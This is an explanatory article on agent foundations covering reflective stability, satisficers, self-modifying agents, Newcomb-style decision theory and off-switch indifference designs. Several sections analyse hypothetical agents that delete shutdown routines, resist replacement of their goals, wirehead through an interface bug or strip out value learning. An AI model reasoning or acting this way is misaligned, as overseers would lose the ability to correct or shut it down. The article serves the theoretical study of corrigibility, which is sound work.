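# Reflective Stability, and Satisficers as Agents That Do Not Maximise

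## Agents, utility functions and self-modification

A property of an agent is reflectively stable, roughly, if the agent would keep it when choosing what to become. Theorists apply this condition to agents that can rewrite themselves or build other agents. The idea belongs to agent foundations, a field that uses decision theory, probability and logic to study idealised decision-makers. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions based on what it expects them to cause.

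The usual example is an agent that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) described a machine far more intelligent than any human whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. His point was that a highly intelligent agent need not have humanlike motives. According to *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the alignment researchers' discussion site Alignment Forum, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. A much more modest version, an agent that runs a small workshop, is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

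### Utility and expected utility

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number representing how much the agent wants it, where "wants" is shorthand and doesn't require the agent to feel anything. For the simplest paperclip agent, the number is the count of paperclips, so a tray with ten clips has utility 10 and an empty tray has utility 0. *Paperclip maximizer*, a page in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI alignment, also takes into account how long the clips last. Its definition multiplies the number of paperclips by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe, so a clip that rusts away in a year adds less than one that survives a century.

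Most actions have uncertain results, so the agent also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action, written E(U), is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

E(U) = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Suppose the workshop has two machines. The fast one makes ten paperclips per run, but one time in ten it jams and makes none. The slow one never jams and makes eight. For an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips made, the fast machine has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, although no single run makes nine clips, and the slow machine has an expected utility of 8. The agent therefore runs the fast machine.

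A different utility function can reverse the choice. Suppose the agent needs only eight paperclips, so its utility is 1 if at least eight exist and 0 otherwise. The fast machine now has an expected utility of 0.9, and the slow one has an expected utility of 1. This agent and the original both rank their options by expected utility and have the same beliefs about the machines, so this agent's caution comes entirely from its utility function.

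Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent's preferences follow this ranking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, meaning rationality about means to given ends. One argument for it comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and it assumes four things about them:

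- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: for any lottery that lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good. For the clip-counting agent, a sure eight paperclips is as good as an 80 per cent chance of ten and a 20 per cent chance of none.
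- Independence: if the agent prefers the fast machine to the slow one, it also prefers a coin toss between the fast machine and a day's rest to a coin toss between the slow machine and a day's rest.

If an agent's preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they are for the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Each axiom has critics, and some alternatives to maximising drop one of the axioms.

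### Policies, maximisers and ties

Agents usually make a series of choices. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a standard model in which, at each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The workshop agent's policy might include "if the fast machine has jammed twice today, use the slow one" and "if the wire is running low, order more", as well as instructions for events that never happen, such as fires and floods.

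In this model, the agent receives utility at each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later utility count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a unit of utility one step away counts for 0.9 and a unit two steps away counts for 0.81. The agent can then compare whole policies by the discounted utility it expects from each.

Under this definition, self-modification replaces an agent's policy, but learning does not. An agent that runs the fast machine in the morning, sees it jam, and avoids it in the afternoon may have followed a single policy all day, because the policy already specified what to do after a jam. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about standard learning algorithms, which change their responses with experience but still count as following one policy.

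A maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, whether the options are single actions or entire policies. It need not be omniscient. According to Arbital, an agent that values paperclips qualifies if, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips.

Every policy maximises some utility function. Everitt and colleagues show this, at least for agents that cannot modify themselves, by defining a utility function that gives the highest score whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. For example, a machine that bends one paperclip and then stands idle for ever perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. Knowing that an agent is a maximiser therefore helps us predict its actions only if we can specify what it maximises independently of its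 behaviour.

Sometimes two options share the top score. If the slow machine made nine paperclips instead of eight, both machines would have an expected utility of 9, and the maximiser would need a tie-breaking rule to choose between them. The rule could be a coin toss, the order in which the options appear in memory, or a preference for the plan that uses less electricity. Maximisers seldom need such a rule, because plans in a complicated world rarely have exactly equal expected utility.

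### Rewriting oneself and building a successor

An agent that runs on a computer is part of the world it acts on, and some of its actions can affect that computer. Everitt and colleagues represent this by splitting every action into two parts. The first does something in the world, such as starting a machine, and the second specifies the policy that will choose the next action. In this model, an agent that does not modify itself specifies its current policy again at every step.

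The names can be computer programs, in which case choosing a policy means choosing what code to run next. There are always more policies than names, so the agent cannot choose some policies. In the model, the agent can make any available change to itself at any moment and knows which of its actions do so. Real systems will have fewer opportunities to change themselves and will know less about which actions have that effect.

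The changes need not be deliberate. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is at one extreme. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. A Mars rover that accidentally damages its computer by driving into a rock, an example from Everitt and colleagues, is at the other. In both cases, the agent's behaviour and policy change.

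If the paperclip agent cannot edit itself because its code sits on a chip that nothing can overwrite, it can still write a new program, load it onto a second computer and hand over control of the workshop. Much of the later debate about satisficers draws on a short post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), and a reader noted in the discussion beneath it that an agent without access to its own code could build another kind of agent instead. Doing so takes little extra effort for software, and Bostrom observed that once the first artificial mind exists, and given hardware to store it, the cost of one more copy is close to zero.

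Theorists treat self-modification and building a new agent as one decision, because in both the agent is choosing what will act later. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes a predecessor that deliberately modifies a successor, and adds that people usually picture the two as one agent at different times. Below, "successor" means either the agent that acts after a self-modification or a new agent that the first one builds.

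Suppose a paperclip maximiser's present program can expect to make nine paperclips an hour. A candidate replacement would make twenty an hour, but has a one in five chance of failing to start and making none. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16, so the maximiser adopts it. The calculation is the same whether the new program overwrites the old one or runs on another computer. A second candidate makes superb staples but no paperclips, so its expected utility is 0. The staple program would rank a world full of staples very highly, but the present program makes the choice, and it counts only paperclips.

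Bostrom stated the general principle that an agent evaluates its options at each moment by the goals it holds at that moment, so changing its own top goal will generally be irrational. He limited the claim to agents with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Human beings, whose drives compete and shift from one state to another, may not have a top goal.

An agent that builds a successor may continue to exist and compete with it for resources such as wire, whereas an agent that overwrites itself does not. This difference makes it harder to predict what each option will lead to. The agent still chooses between them in the same way, because it can include its own continued existence among the outcomes it weighs.

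### Why theorists looked for alternatives to maximisers

A paperclip maximiser has no level of output at which it is finished. If one plan yields a million paperclips and spares a town, and another yields a million and one but destroys the town, it chooses the second, because its utility function counts only paperclips. In Bostrom's version, the agent turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The practical fear concerns mistakes, because people who write utility functions will leave things out. Alignment researchers use "paperclip maximiser", as a comment on Arbital explains, for any agent whose goal differs from what people want. An omission may do no harm while the agent's plans are modest, since a workshop can make a hundred paperclips a day without damaging the town. The harder the agent optimises, the more it sacrifices whatever the function omits.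 Designers cannot count on correcting the function later, because an agent that judges every change by its present goal will, as Everitt and colleagues note, resist having that goal replaced. The amount of harm depends on what the agent is able to do, and a maximiser confined to one workshop and one spool of wire could do little.

A natural response is to ask for an agent that accepts a good enough outcome instead of maximising. Such an agent, called a satisficer, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. The idea goes back to work by the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon in the 1950s, and it has several competing formal readings.

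Simon was concerned with people and firms, and with the limits of calculation. The classical theory of choice required a decision-maker to attach a value to every possible outcome and rank them all. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that anyone does this in situations of any complexity. He proposed a simpler scheme in which outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might set $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. The scheme can greatly reduce the calculation needed. Simon roughly estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than a hundred variations in each of the two positions he tried.

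The word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", appeared in a companion paper the next year. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), described satisficing as a search in which the decision-maker forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to look for and stops at the first one that meets it.

Simon's satisficers stop because they cannot compute any further. Theorists of advanced agents took up the idea because they wanted an agent to stop even when it could go much further. Armstrong gave the example of a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten. It does not need to look for a better plan, but it has no objection to one. A reader of Armstrong's post offered it a choice between a certain twenty paperclips and a 90 per cent chance of an astronomically large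 number, with nothing otherwise. A reply pointed out that the satisficer is indifferent between the two, since both clear the threshold, and so needs a tie-breaker. A satisficer may need one in almost every decision, whereas a maximiser hardly ever does.

A satisficer's threshold and tie-breaking rule are lines in a program, and the agent may be able to rewrite them or leave them out of a successor it builds. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that designers of highly capable systems must therefore both build in desirable properties and make sure the system will have no motive to remove them. A paperclip maximiser keeps its goal because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. It is much less clear that a satisficer has a comparable reason to keep its threshold.

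## Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Whether a satisficer keeps its threshold depends on which replacements it would accept. It might accept another satisficer, or it might also refuse everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the first condition reflective consistency and the second reflective stability in entries he wrote for Arbital.

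Consider an agent that has some property P and must choose a successor from a set of candidates. It approves a candidate if its decision criterion permits that choice, so a maximiser approves only the top scorers and a satisficer approves all that reach its threshold. The two conditions are:

- P is reflectively consistent if an agent with P approves at least one successor that has P.
- P is reflectively stable if an agent with P approves only successors that have P.

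Let A be the set of approved candidates and H the set of candidates that have P. Consistency means that at least one approved candidate has P (A ∩ H ≠ ∅), and stability means that every approved candidate has P (A ⊆ H).

Suppose the workshop has three candidate programs. One is a satisficer expected to make ten paperclips an hour, another is a maximiser expected to make sixteen, and the third makes only staples. A paperclip maximiser approves only the sixteen-clip program. Its goal is stable, because candidates with other goals nearly always score lower. A satisficer with a threshold of nine approves both paperclip programs. Satisficing is therefore consistent, because it approves a satisficer, but not stable, because it also approves a maximiser. Arbital's *Reflective stability* reaches the same conclusion, although theorists dispute whether satisficers are always consistent.

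A satisficer that approves of building a maximiser may never build one, perhaps because its tie-breaking rule favours satisficers, but satisficing would still be unstable by this definition. The difference between consistency and stability grows over many generations. If P is stable in every situation that the agent's descendants meet, each approved successor has P and approves only successors with P, so the whole line keeps it. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee that the line keeps P. If each satisficer in a line tossed a coin between building a satisficer and building a maximiser, and each maximiser built another maximiser, the chance that the tenth successor was still a satisficer would be 1 in 1,024.

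### What the two conditions depend on

Both conditions apply to particular aspects of an agent, not to the agent as a whole. Arbital defines an agent as stable "in some regard". The paperclip maximiser, for example, is stable in its goal but readily replaces its code, hardware and methods of bending wire.

The verdict also depends on the available candidates. If the workshop contains no maximiser, the same satisficer approves only the other satisficer, and satisficing is stable as long as there are no other candidates. A designer could try to make satisficing stable by limiting what the agent can write or build, but that stability would disappear once the agent found a way round the limits.

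An agent may approve no successors at all. For example, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips rejects every candidate if they would all make eight or fewer. It is then vacuously true that every successor it approves is a satisficer, because it approves none. Every property of the agent is therefore stable without being consistent. An agent with a rule against all new code is stable in the same way, and it can never repair a fault in itself. Theorists usually treat stability as the stronger condition, but it implies consistency only for an agent that approves something.

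Reflective stability also depends on the environment. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined a superintelligence that offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000. It will kill the parent's three-year-old daughter unless the parent chooses by taking whichever box comes first in the alphabet. The superintelligence monitors the parent's thoughts, so taking box A after working out that this saves the child does not help. A parent who ordinarily maximises expected utility, and who could edit her own code, would add an exception that makes her choose alphabetically between seven and eight that morning, so maximising is not stable in this environment. A paperclip maximiser would likewise give up its goal if someone reliably offered it enough paperclips to do so.

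Yudkowsky did not count this against maximising, because the superintelligence favours one way of deciding regardless of what decision it leads to. He proposed judging agents only on dilemmas in which the payoff depends only on the decision, not on the algorithm that produced it.

### The causal decision theorist

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the action with the best expected effects. It gives no weight to what an action indicates about things the action cannot affect. In a thought experiment known as Newcomb's problem, this leads such an agent to rewrite itself.

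A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only B, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor leaves before the agent chooses. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Taking only B has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and taking both adds $1,000 to that. Since the choice can no longer affect p, the causal agent takes both boxes. If the predictor is right, the agent gets only $1,000.

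Suppose it is noon, the agent cares only about money, and the predictor will scan the agent's code at three o'clock before filling the boxes. The agent can leave its code alone or add an exception that makes it take only box B in Newcomb's problem. If it leaves the code alone, the predictor will find a two-boxer and leave B empty, so the agent will get $1,000. If it adds the exception, the predictor will find a one-boxer and put $1,000,000 in B. The edit happens before the scan and causes B to be full, so by the agent's own causal standard the edit is better by $999,000.

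The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability q, the two options are worth:

Keep the code: (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Add the exception: q × $1,000,000

The code with the exception has the higher expected payoff whenever q is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent expects $11,000 from its present code and $990,000 from the new code.

Any candidate successor that wants only money and still chooses by causal effects will take both boxes, so it can do no better than the present code. The agent therefore approves no causal decision theorist as its successor, and causal decision theory fails even the weaker condition. Yudkowsky did not claim that the agent would pick this particular patch, since it might prefer some third algorithm to both. The result also depends on the environment, because an agent that never expects to meet a predictor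 has no reason to edit itself.

After the edit, the agent takes only box B when the prediction draws on a scan of its new code, but it still takes both boxes when the prediction draws on a scan of the original. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes this design (CDT stands for causal decision theory). Suppose another predictor scanned the code at 11:59, a minute before the edit. A causal agent at noon reasons that nothing it writes can alter what that predictor has learned, so it writes a successor that takes both boxes from this predictor and collects $1,000 more whatever box B holds. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty. The successor ignores every forecast based on information from before the edit, however accurate. If the predictor worked from a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth, as in an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*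 (2024), no edit made later in life would lead the agent to take only box B.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) found the same cut-off in a game between an agent and its exact copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before it is copied, a causal agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it does not make this change, because the copy is now separate and the change cannot affect it, even though the two will in fact decide alike.

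Missing the cut-off can be expensive. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher obtains a wealthy agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the agent will pay. The agent then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. An agent disposed to take that chance would be safe, because the researcher could read the disposition in the original code. The causal agent reasons that its edit cannot affect a forecast based on the older code, and that once the virus is released, losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If it is certain that the researcher will expect payment and release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the edit.

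Once the agent has rewritten itself, it seems to stop changing its design. According to Arbital, every later successor inherits the same cut-off, and Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* lists the rewritten design among those that appear consistent. If so, the agent's indifference to older predictions would be permanent.

Many philosophers think that taking both boxes is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz, for example, grants that most people who do so leave with $1,000 while most who take one box leave with a million, but still considers two-boxing rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one box would have brought. His defence concerns the choice in front of the boxes, so it is compatible with the claim that a causal agent would edit itself beforehand. Under the definition, an agent that would do so is reflectively inconsistent, even if two-boxing is rational.

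Another reply does affect the claim. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* discusses an agent that suspects it may be a simulation that the predictor is running to make its forecast. If the agent is simulated, taking one box causes the real box to be full. If s is the probability that the agent is the simulation, one-boxing gains s × $1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × $1,000, so it is worthwhile even if s is only one in a thousand. A causal agent that reasons this way takes only box B without any rewriting. The reply requires the simulated agent to care about money that goes to its real counterpart, and it is less plausible for predictors that do not run simulations.

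A causal decision theorist could also be reflectively consistent simply because it is attached to its own algorithm. Yudkowsky described an agent so proud of its way of thinking that no sum of money would persuade it to change, and called it consistent "only trivially". An agent with any other algorithm would also be consistent if it were equally attached to that algorithm.

He used the term in an older and wider sense, in which an agent is reflectively inconsistent whenever it wishes it had a different decision algorithm, even if it cannot change. A satisficer that would accept a maximiser but does not wish to become one is reflectively consistent in this sense too.

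### Off-switches and indifference

The difference between the two conditions matters when designing an off-switch. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should neither prevent people from pressing the switch nor cause them to press it, and it should preserve the switch in itself and in any successor it builds. A paperclip maximiser with a shutdown routine simply added on expects to make fewer paperclips if the routine runs, so it removes the routine when it can. Having a working off-switch is therefore not even reflectively consistent for this agent.

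Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to the switch. In his original scheme, the agent has a normal goal and a shutdown goal. Pressing the switch replaces the first with the second and adds a bonus equal to the difference in expected utility. If the agent expects 100 from its normal goal and 40 from shutting down properly, the bonus is 60, and the agent has no reason to care whether anyone presses the switch. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Benja Fallenstein found a flaw, which Arbital explains. If the agent deletes its shutdown routine, the most it can expect under the shutdown goal drops from 40 to 0. If the scheme then recalculates the bonus, the bonus rises to 100 and the total stays the same. The agent loses nothing by deleting the routine, so it will do so as soon as keeping the routine is even slightly inconvenient.

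*A probabilistic off-switch that the agent is indifferent to* describes a later design in which a program draws a random number between 0 and 10¹⁰⁰, and the switch is defective only if the number is 0. The agent receives its ordinary utility in that case and almost none otherwise. It therefore acts as though the switch were broken, and has little to gain from the lengthy computation needed to check. Armstrong pointed out in the discussion that the agent could build a second agent to pursue the ordinary goal and then shut itself down. The design permits such a successor but does not require it, and he described the design as "like most indifference designs, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable." The designer accepted the point and later withdrew the recommendation to read the post. Armstrong made the claim about "most" indifference designs informally and without proof, although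 he had proposed the first design of this type and knew the others well.

These agents are in the same position as the satisficer. They are indifferent between successors that have a working switch and successors that lack one, so they may approve either.

### Good agents, changing agents and unapproved changes

The paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal, although most people would prefer that it were not. In an example from Arbital, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he foresees the killings and objects to them now. The paperclip maximiser uses the same form of reasoning to refuse a pill that would make it care about people. Arbital calls goals a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, meaning a feature with several possible settings, each of which preserves itself. It also counts decision theories and priors, the probabilities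 that an agent starts from before it has any evidence.

This matters to designers because a self-improving system will correct some of their mistakes and keep others. A system has reason to fix its bad poker play or a crash caused by a picture of a dolphin, but a system that wants paperclips has no reason to regard that as a problem. One commenter on the entry suggested that designers would not have to choose every setting correctly if they built a system that defers to the settings people would endorse on reflection. Someone objected in reply that a system trained to predict human judgement might learn a simpler rule that fits ordinary cases and fails in strange ones. The proposal also requires the deference itself to be stable, while the system's provisional prior and decision theory should be open to change.

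An agent can be stable in one respect and change a great deal in others. An agent with a stable prior wants its copies to start from the same prior or from that prior updated on the evidence, so its beliefs can change every day. The paperclip maximiser could replace every line of its program over a century and still judge outcomes by the number of paperclips.

Both definitions cover only successors that the agent approves. The Mars rover that hit a rock never approved its new policy. Selection can also change agents gradually without their approval. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of a satisficing program, each with small copying errors, and every month keeps the ten that earn the most. After a few years the survivors may behave much like maximisers, though none of them approved the change. Change can also start inside an agent, if a planning routine it relies on acquires aims of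 its own and gains control of the agent's actions.

An agent can even approve each step and still do worse on its real objective. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which a system's true score falls because its proxy objective differs from its real one, although the system never modifies its goals. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that, in systems built on language models, an update may change the mechanism that selects later successors, in which case developers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old mechanism.

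An agent with a stable goal also has a motive to prevent changes it has not approved. Whether it succeeds depends on how early it notices the change and what it can do about it.

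## When an agent that rewrites itself still optimises one goal

A paperclip maximiser may replace its whole program several times and still be working for paperclips throughout. To tell whether it is, we need a test that covers its rewrites as well as its ordinary actions. An agent's behaviour is consistent with optimising a utility function U if its whole policy, including every choice to rewrite itself, has the highest expected U of all the policies available to it:

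E(U | π) ≥ E(U | π′) for every available policy π′

Here π is the agent's initial policy, and its consequences include whatever the agent's successors do. U is the agent's original utility function. If a successor has a different utility function, its ranking of outcomes doesn't affect the test. Everitt and colleagues likewise measure performance by the expected discounted sum of the agent's original utility, given the policies that will actually be in force at each later step.

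Suppose the workshop agent has ten hours and makes nine paperclips an hour. It can spend one hour, during which it makes none, installing a program that lets it make twelve an hour. Without the program, it makes 90 paperclips. If it installs the program at once, it makes 9 × 12 = 108, and if it waits until eight hours have passed, it makes 8 × 9 + 1 × 12 = 84. Only the immediate rewrite is consistent with optimising the number of paperclips. An agent that never rewrote itself would fall 18 short of the maximum, even if it ran its machines perfectly all day.

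Another agent makes paperclips for five hours, then switches instantly to a program that makes staples as efficiently as possible. Each program maximises its own utility function, but the agent makes only 45 paperclips that day, so its overall behaviour fails to maximise the original utility function.

An agent can pass the test without keeping U. For example, a paperclip maximiser passes if it gives up its goal because someone reliably offers it enough paperclips to do so, even if it then makes staples instead. Its goal is unstable in this environment, but its behaviour as a whole still optimises the original goal.

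### The objection that every agent passes

An objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, seems to make this test uninformative. He was replying to the argument that highly intelligent agents must act as expected utility maximisers and will therefore pursue goals. Shah pointed out that every policy maximises some utility function over complete histories, so calling an agent an expected utility maximiser does not show that it has a goal in the ordinary sense.

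The objection applies equally to agents that rewrite themselves, including the one that switched to staples after five hours. If any function can count as a goal, every agent optimises one goal for as long as it exists, however it rewrites itself.

One remedy is to restrict what U can depend on. Everitt and colleagues require utility functions to be modification-independent, which means that the utility of a history depends on the agent's actions in the world and its percepts, but not on which policies or utility functions it chose for itself. This excludes a function that rewards the rewrite itself, but still allows "paperclips in the first five hours plus staples in the last five", which does not depend on the agent's code and fits the switching agent's behaviour perfectly.

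We can test whether a self-rewriting agent, like any other maximiser, maximises U once we specify U independently of the agent's behaviour. We might take U from its design documents, or from choices it made before it could rewrite itself. Almost any behaviour then fails the test for a given U, as making staples does when U is the number of paperclips.

A stronger restriction lets us rule out some behaviour without knowing U. Suppose U depends only on what the agent has at the end of the day, and more wire is always better. No such function fits an agent that would give up some wire to exchange paperclips for pins, pins for staples, and staples for paperclips, since it could end up with the paperclips it started with and less wire. Even then we have to know what the agent would do in several situations, because after a single run we can always find a function that ranks the final result above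 everything else.

The axioms of expected utility do not supply this restriction, because they apply equally well to preferences over complete histories. Shah's objection is correct as far as it goes, and anyone who expects an agent to care about outcomes needs a further reason. The way people build the agent may provide one, since developers who grade a system on its results will tend to discard versions that use up wire going in circles. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputes the conclusion that Shah and others drew. She thinks the arguments do create a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This pressure is compatible with Shah's point that the axioms alone do not logically imply such behaviour.

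### The argument that agents keep their goals

If U is fixed and concerns the world, we can ask whether an agent that optimises U would ever replace it. The best-known argument that it would not comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. He claimed that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, although some exceptional ones will want to modify them. The argument needs four premises:

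- The agent chooses actions by their expected consequences, which it scores with the utility function it has when it chooses.
- Replacing that function is one of its actions, and the agent can foresee what a successor with the new function would do.
- A successor with a different function would achieve less of what the present function values.
- The replacement has no other effect that makes up for this loss.

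It follows that the agent expects more utility from keeping its function than from replacing it, so it keeps it.

The standard illustration is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill. His refusal depends on four conditions: he judges the killings by the values he has now, he knows what the pill does, his later self would be able to kill, and nobody is offering him anything in return. If any of these changes, the refusal no longer follows. A Gandhi who cared only about how contented he would feel later might take the pill if murderers were contented people. One who mistook it for an aspirin would have no reason to refuse. On a desert island, he would have no one to kill. If someone credibly promised to spare a thousand people if he took the pill, he might save more lives by accepting than he could take afterwards. Arbital therefore says only that an agent will choose successors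 with its own goal "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on his paper, describes an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, either through a random change or at an arsonist's suggestion. The agent then works against its original goal, which is worse than neglecting it. Since one edit can affect everything an agent does afterwards, Omohundro expected self-modifying agents to study themselves closely before changing anything. He also expected them to state their goals explicitly, because a goal left implicit in an algorithm is easy to damage by accident, and later versions of the agent will make edits too.

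Omohundro described three cases in which an agent would change its utility function. In one, the function refers to itself, such as "the total time for which my stored utility function has the value zero", and the agent maximises it by overwriting the function with zero. In another, the function takes up a lot of storage, so the agent may delete parts it does not expect to use. He thought these two cases unlikely in practice.

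He found the remaining case more interesting and credited it to Carl Shulman. In this case, a rival can steal wire worth 100 paperclips, and punishing the thief would leave the agent with 20 fewer. An ordinary paperclip maximiser would not punish a past theft, because doing so produces no paperclips, and a rival who knows this will steal. If the agent adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and lets the rival inspect the result, the rival leaves the wire alone and the agent is 100 paperclips better off. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, mention a friendlier version, in which an agent changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, making other agents more willing to deal with it.

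All of these changes pass the test for goal-consistent behaviour, because the original function ranks them highest. They are exceptions only to the claim that the agent will keep that function.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem and found two kinds of agent to which it does not apply. They start from the value function, the rule by which an agent scores its options. When an agent can rewrite itself, this rule has to settle which utility function scores a future step and which policy the agent assumes will be acting by then. Three combinations matter:

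Hedonistic: E[u_next(h) + γ × V(h, present policy)]

Ignorant: E[u_now(h) + γ × V(h, present policy)]

Realistic: E[u_now(h) + γ × V(h, next policy)]

In each line, h is the history after the coming step, γ is the discount factor, and V is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule. The hedonistic agent scores each step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The other two use their current utility function to score the entire future. Only the realistic agent takes into account that its successor will choose the later actions.

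One example is a chess program that enters its moves as text, such as "Knight F3", and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Its initial utility function equals the reward. A bug in the interface lets the program enter a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

The hedonistic agent enters the command. With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible total, while playing chess for an average reward of 0.4 adds up to 4. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to the constant function is always optimal for such an agent, and note that this holds even if the agent correctly predicts which policy it will follow later. After the switch, the program no longer needs to win at chess. In the worst case, its only aim is to survive so that it keeps receiving the maximum utility, and people may find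 it hard to stop. In milder cases, it is indifferent to being shut down.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to the command. It gives the same score to any two plans that begin with the same chess move, even if one of them also installs a program that will play terribly, because it assumes that its present policy will make all the later moves. Whether it installs that program therefore depends on how it breaks ties. Designers can easily build an ignorant agent by accident if they treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on. Knowledge alone does not prevent this, because an agent could have an accurate model of self-modification and still score its options by the ignorant rule.

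The realistic agent rejects the command because it predicts that a successor whose utility is always 1 would have no reason to win, and it evaluates the lost games with its current utility function.

The theorem covers realistic agents whose initial policy is optimal. It assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and that both its utility function and its beliefs are modification-independent. For beliefs, this means that the probability of each percept depends on what the agent does in the world and not on what code it runs. Under these assumptions, at every step t and for every sequence of percepts:

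Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

Q(h, a) is the value, according to the original utility function, of taking action a after history h. The policy the agent has reached by step t, πₜ, therefore chooses actions exactly as good as those its initial policy, π₁, would have chosen at that point.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor. Like the agent, the successor makes nine paperclips an hour, but it makes none after a power cut. If the probability of a power cut is 1 per cent, the successor's expected output is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, which is less than the 9 the agent expects from its original policy, so an optimal agent will not choose it. The same reasoning excludes any successor that would act suboptimally after a percept the agent considers possible. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same argument applies to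 the step after it.

Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself. He assumed that an agent changes itself only if it strictly gains, and his statement is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way and show that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes. In the terms of the previous section, Hibbard established something like reflective consistency, and Everitt and colleagues established reflective stability. The stable property is optimal behaviour by the original utility function, so a successor may have different code, or even a different utility function, if it acts equally well.

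Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise the quantity that defines performance. The theorem is more useful for identifying the conditions an agent must meet for the goal-preservation argument to apply. It covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor might behave badly in a situation that its own choices prevent. It also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports the result of the game, which would leave the utility function unchanged but corrupt the percepts it takes as input.

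Realistic agents also preserve some features that their designers might have wanted to change, and remove some that the designers wanted to keep. If designers plan to improve the initial utility function as the agent learns about human values, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Designers also often make agents occasionally try actions that seem inferior, so that the agents do not get stuck with a false picture of the world. This usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove this behaviour.

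### Where goal preservation breaks down

In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, Armstrong (2015) called it "almost a theorem" that an expected utility maximiser is stable under self-modification, and listed conditions for the result. The utility function has to be "reasonable", which he did not define. Omohundro's function that rewards its own deletion is presumably not reasonable, and the requirement that utility be modification-independent excludes it from the theorem.

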